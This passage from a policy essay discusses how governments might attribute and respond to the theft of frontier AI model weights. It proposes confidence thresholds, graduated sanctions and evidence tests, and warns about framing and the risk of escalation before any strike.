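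In a related story, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, Chinese hackers also steal Agent-2, in an operation that is "not subtle" but succeeds. A thief who needs the model urgently may not care much whether the victim works out who took it. Attribution would then be easier, but the threat of punishment would have failed to deter the theft.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that tested how officials might behave when they don't know whom to blame. Participants advised the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and they wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The exercises did not involve theft, but they illustrate the danger of choosing a response before testing the main suspicion. For example, measures against a foreign ministry would not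 stop an AI agent that was still copying files.

### A plan for the stolen model

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts what AI security needed most, and a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage scored highest for importance. They say no American office is currently responsible for extending existing deterrence policies to AI. They want the strategy to match kinds of hostile action to levels of response, and to cover cases where the accused state disputes the evidence. They don't say how sure officials should be before responding at each level.

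A plan for the hypothetical theft might look like this. The percentages come from the invented values above, so a real government would need to choose its own.

| Confidence that the state is responsible | Reasonable steps | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|
| Low (below about 60%, or thin evidence) | Stop further losses, preserve logs, warn other AI companies, ask allies about the servers, question the suspected government privately | Whether the contractor, the gang or an AI agent could have acted alone |
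| Moderate (about 60–90%, with some independent evidence) | Protest privately, pause chip licences, impose limited sanctions that officials can lift | Who ordered the theft and who is running the model |
| High (above about 90%, with no reasonable alternative) | Accuse the state publicly with allies, impose broad sanctions, indict individuals if the evidence can be shown | Where every copy is, and what the state would do in reply |

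The steps in the first row mostly don't depend on who is guilty, so officials should take them on the first day. Asking the suspected government privately requires even less evidence than protesting, and the answer may be informative. For example, an innocent government might offer logs from servers on its territory.

Suppose officials start with a 45% probability that the foreign intelligence service was responsible, with the rest divided between the contractor, the gang and other explanations. That is too low for sanctions. Payment records then show that the service was renting the servers during the theft. If such records are four times as likely to turn up when the service is guilty, the probability rises to about 77%, which is enough for limited sanctions even if delay has halved their value. Later the NSA recovers the recorded phone call, which is ten times as likely if the service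 is guilty, and the probability rises to about 97%.

This passes even the delayed threshold for a strike. But with the values in the table, officials would have little reason to choose a strike at that point, because it would be worth about the same as sanctions and a mistake could not be corrected.

Before doing anything irreversible, such as wrecking a data centre, they should require more than a high percentage:

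- At least two independent kinds of evidence should point to the same state, and one should be something the thief could not easily have planted.
- The evidence should concern this theft, since a record of earlier espionage shows only what the state is capable of.
- The case should survive without its best single item. If the probability falls from 97% to 77% without the phone call, everything depends on the recording being genuine.
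- A separate team should have argued for the contractor, the gang, another state and a stray AI agent, with access to all the intelligence.
- Investigators should have confirmed that the target still holds the weights and that nobody else depends on the same machines.

The last test concerns usefulness as well as guilt. Destroying one data centre achieves little if the thief has a copy in another.

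Baliga and colleagues' warning about mild responses applies to this plan, because a government may keep using the mild responses in the middle row indefinitely. Officials could reduce that risk by giving each temporary measure an expiry date, when they must either strengthen it or drop it. A protest should also leave the government free to do more when better evidence arrives.

### A lower bar or a higher one

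Model theft arguably justifies acting on weaker evidence than other espionage does. The stakes are higher, so an effective response gains more. If keeping chips from the thief were worth 60 instead of 10, the confidence needed to justify sanctions would fall from 60% to 20%. Waiting for proof may also mean punishing a state only after it has built the next model. Gekker and colleagues worry that foreign governments see few consequences in attacking American AI companies. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper about sabotage of AI models, says that the risk of attribution and retaliation already constrains states, though they are still the most likely saboteurs.

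But higher stakes also make a mistake more harmful. If both B and C are six times as large, the threshold doesn't change. A false accusation over a frontier model could bring trade retaliation, end cooperation on AI safety and lead the innocent state to believe its own AI projects are targets. High stakes lower the threshold only when a response is much more useful against a guilty state without being much more harmful to an innocent one. Chip restrictions that officials can lift quickly may meet that condition, but a strike does not.

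The possibility of framing is another reason to require more proof. The harsher the expected retaliation, the more a third state gains by directing it at a rival, and AI agents that imitate known groups could make this easier. Insiders are a different problem, because a theft with an employee's password may leave little evidence of who paid for it. A government that relies on technical traces should expect its evidence to get weaker. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) even suggests that confident attribution could become impossible, but that goes too far for cases with bank records or intercepted calls.

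The best reason to require a high degree of certainty before retaliating is the possibility of war between nuclear powers. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky) warns that retaliating forcefully after every cyberattack could escalate into a catastrophic conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers states sabotaging each other's AI projects, says that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation in US-China relations. Nobody knows exactly what either country would tolerate.

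Better attribution can't remove this risk, because a guilty state may go to war as readily as an innocent one. Suppose a strike has a one in 500 chance of starting a war whose harm would be 10,000 on the scale used above. That adds an expected harm of 20, which cancels the strike's whole gain even if the state is certainly guilty.

The shortage of time is a good reason to restrict chips or freeze assets on moderate evidence, provided officials review the decision within weeks. It is a poor reason to strike, because even complete proof of who stole the model would not show that a strike was worth the danger.
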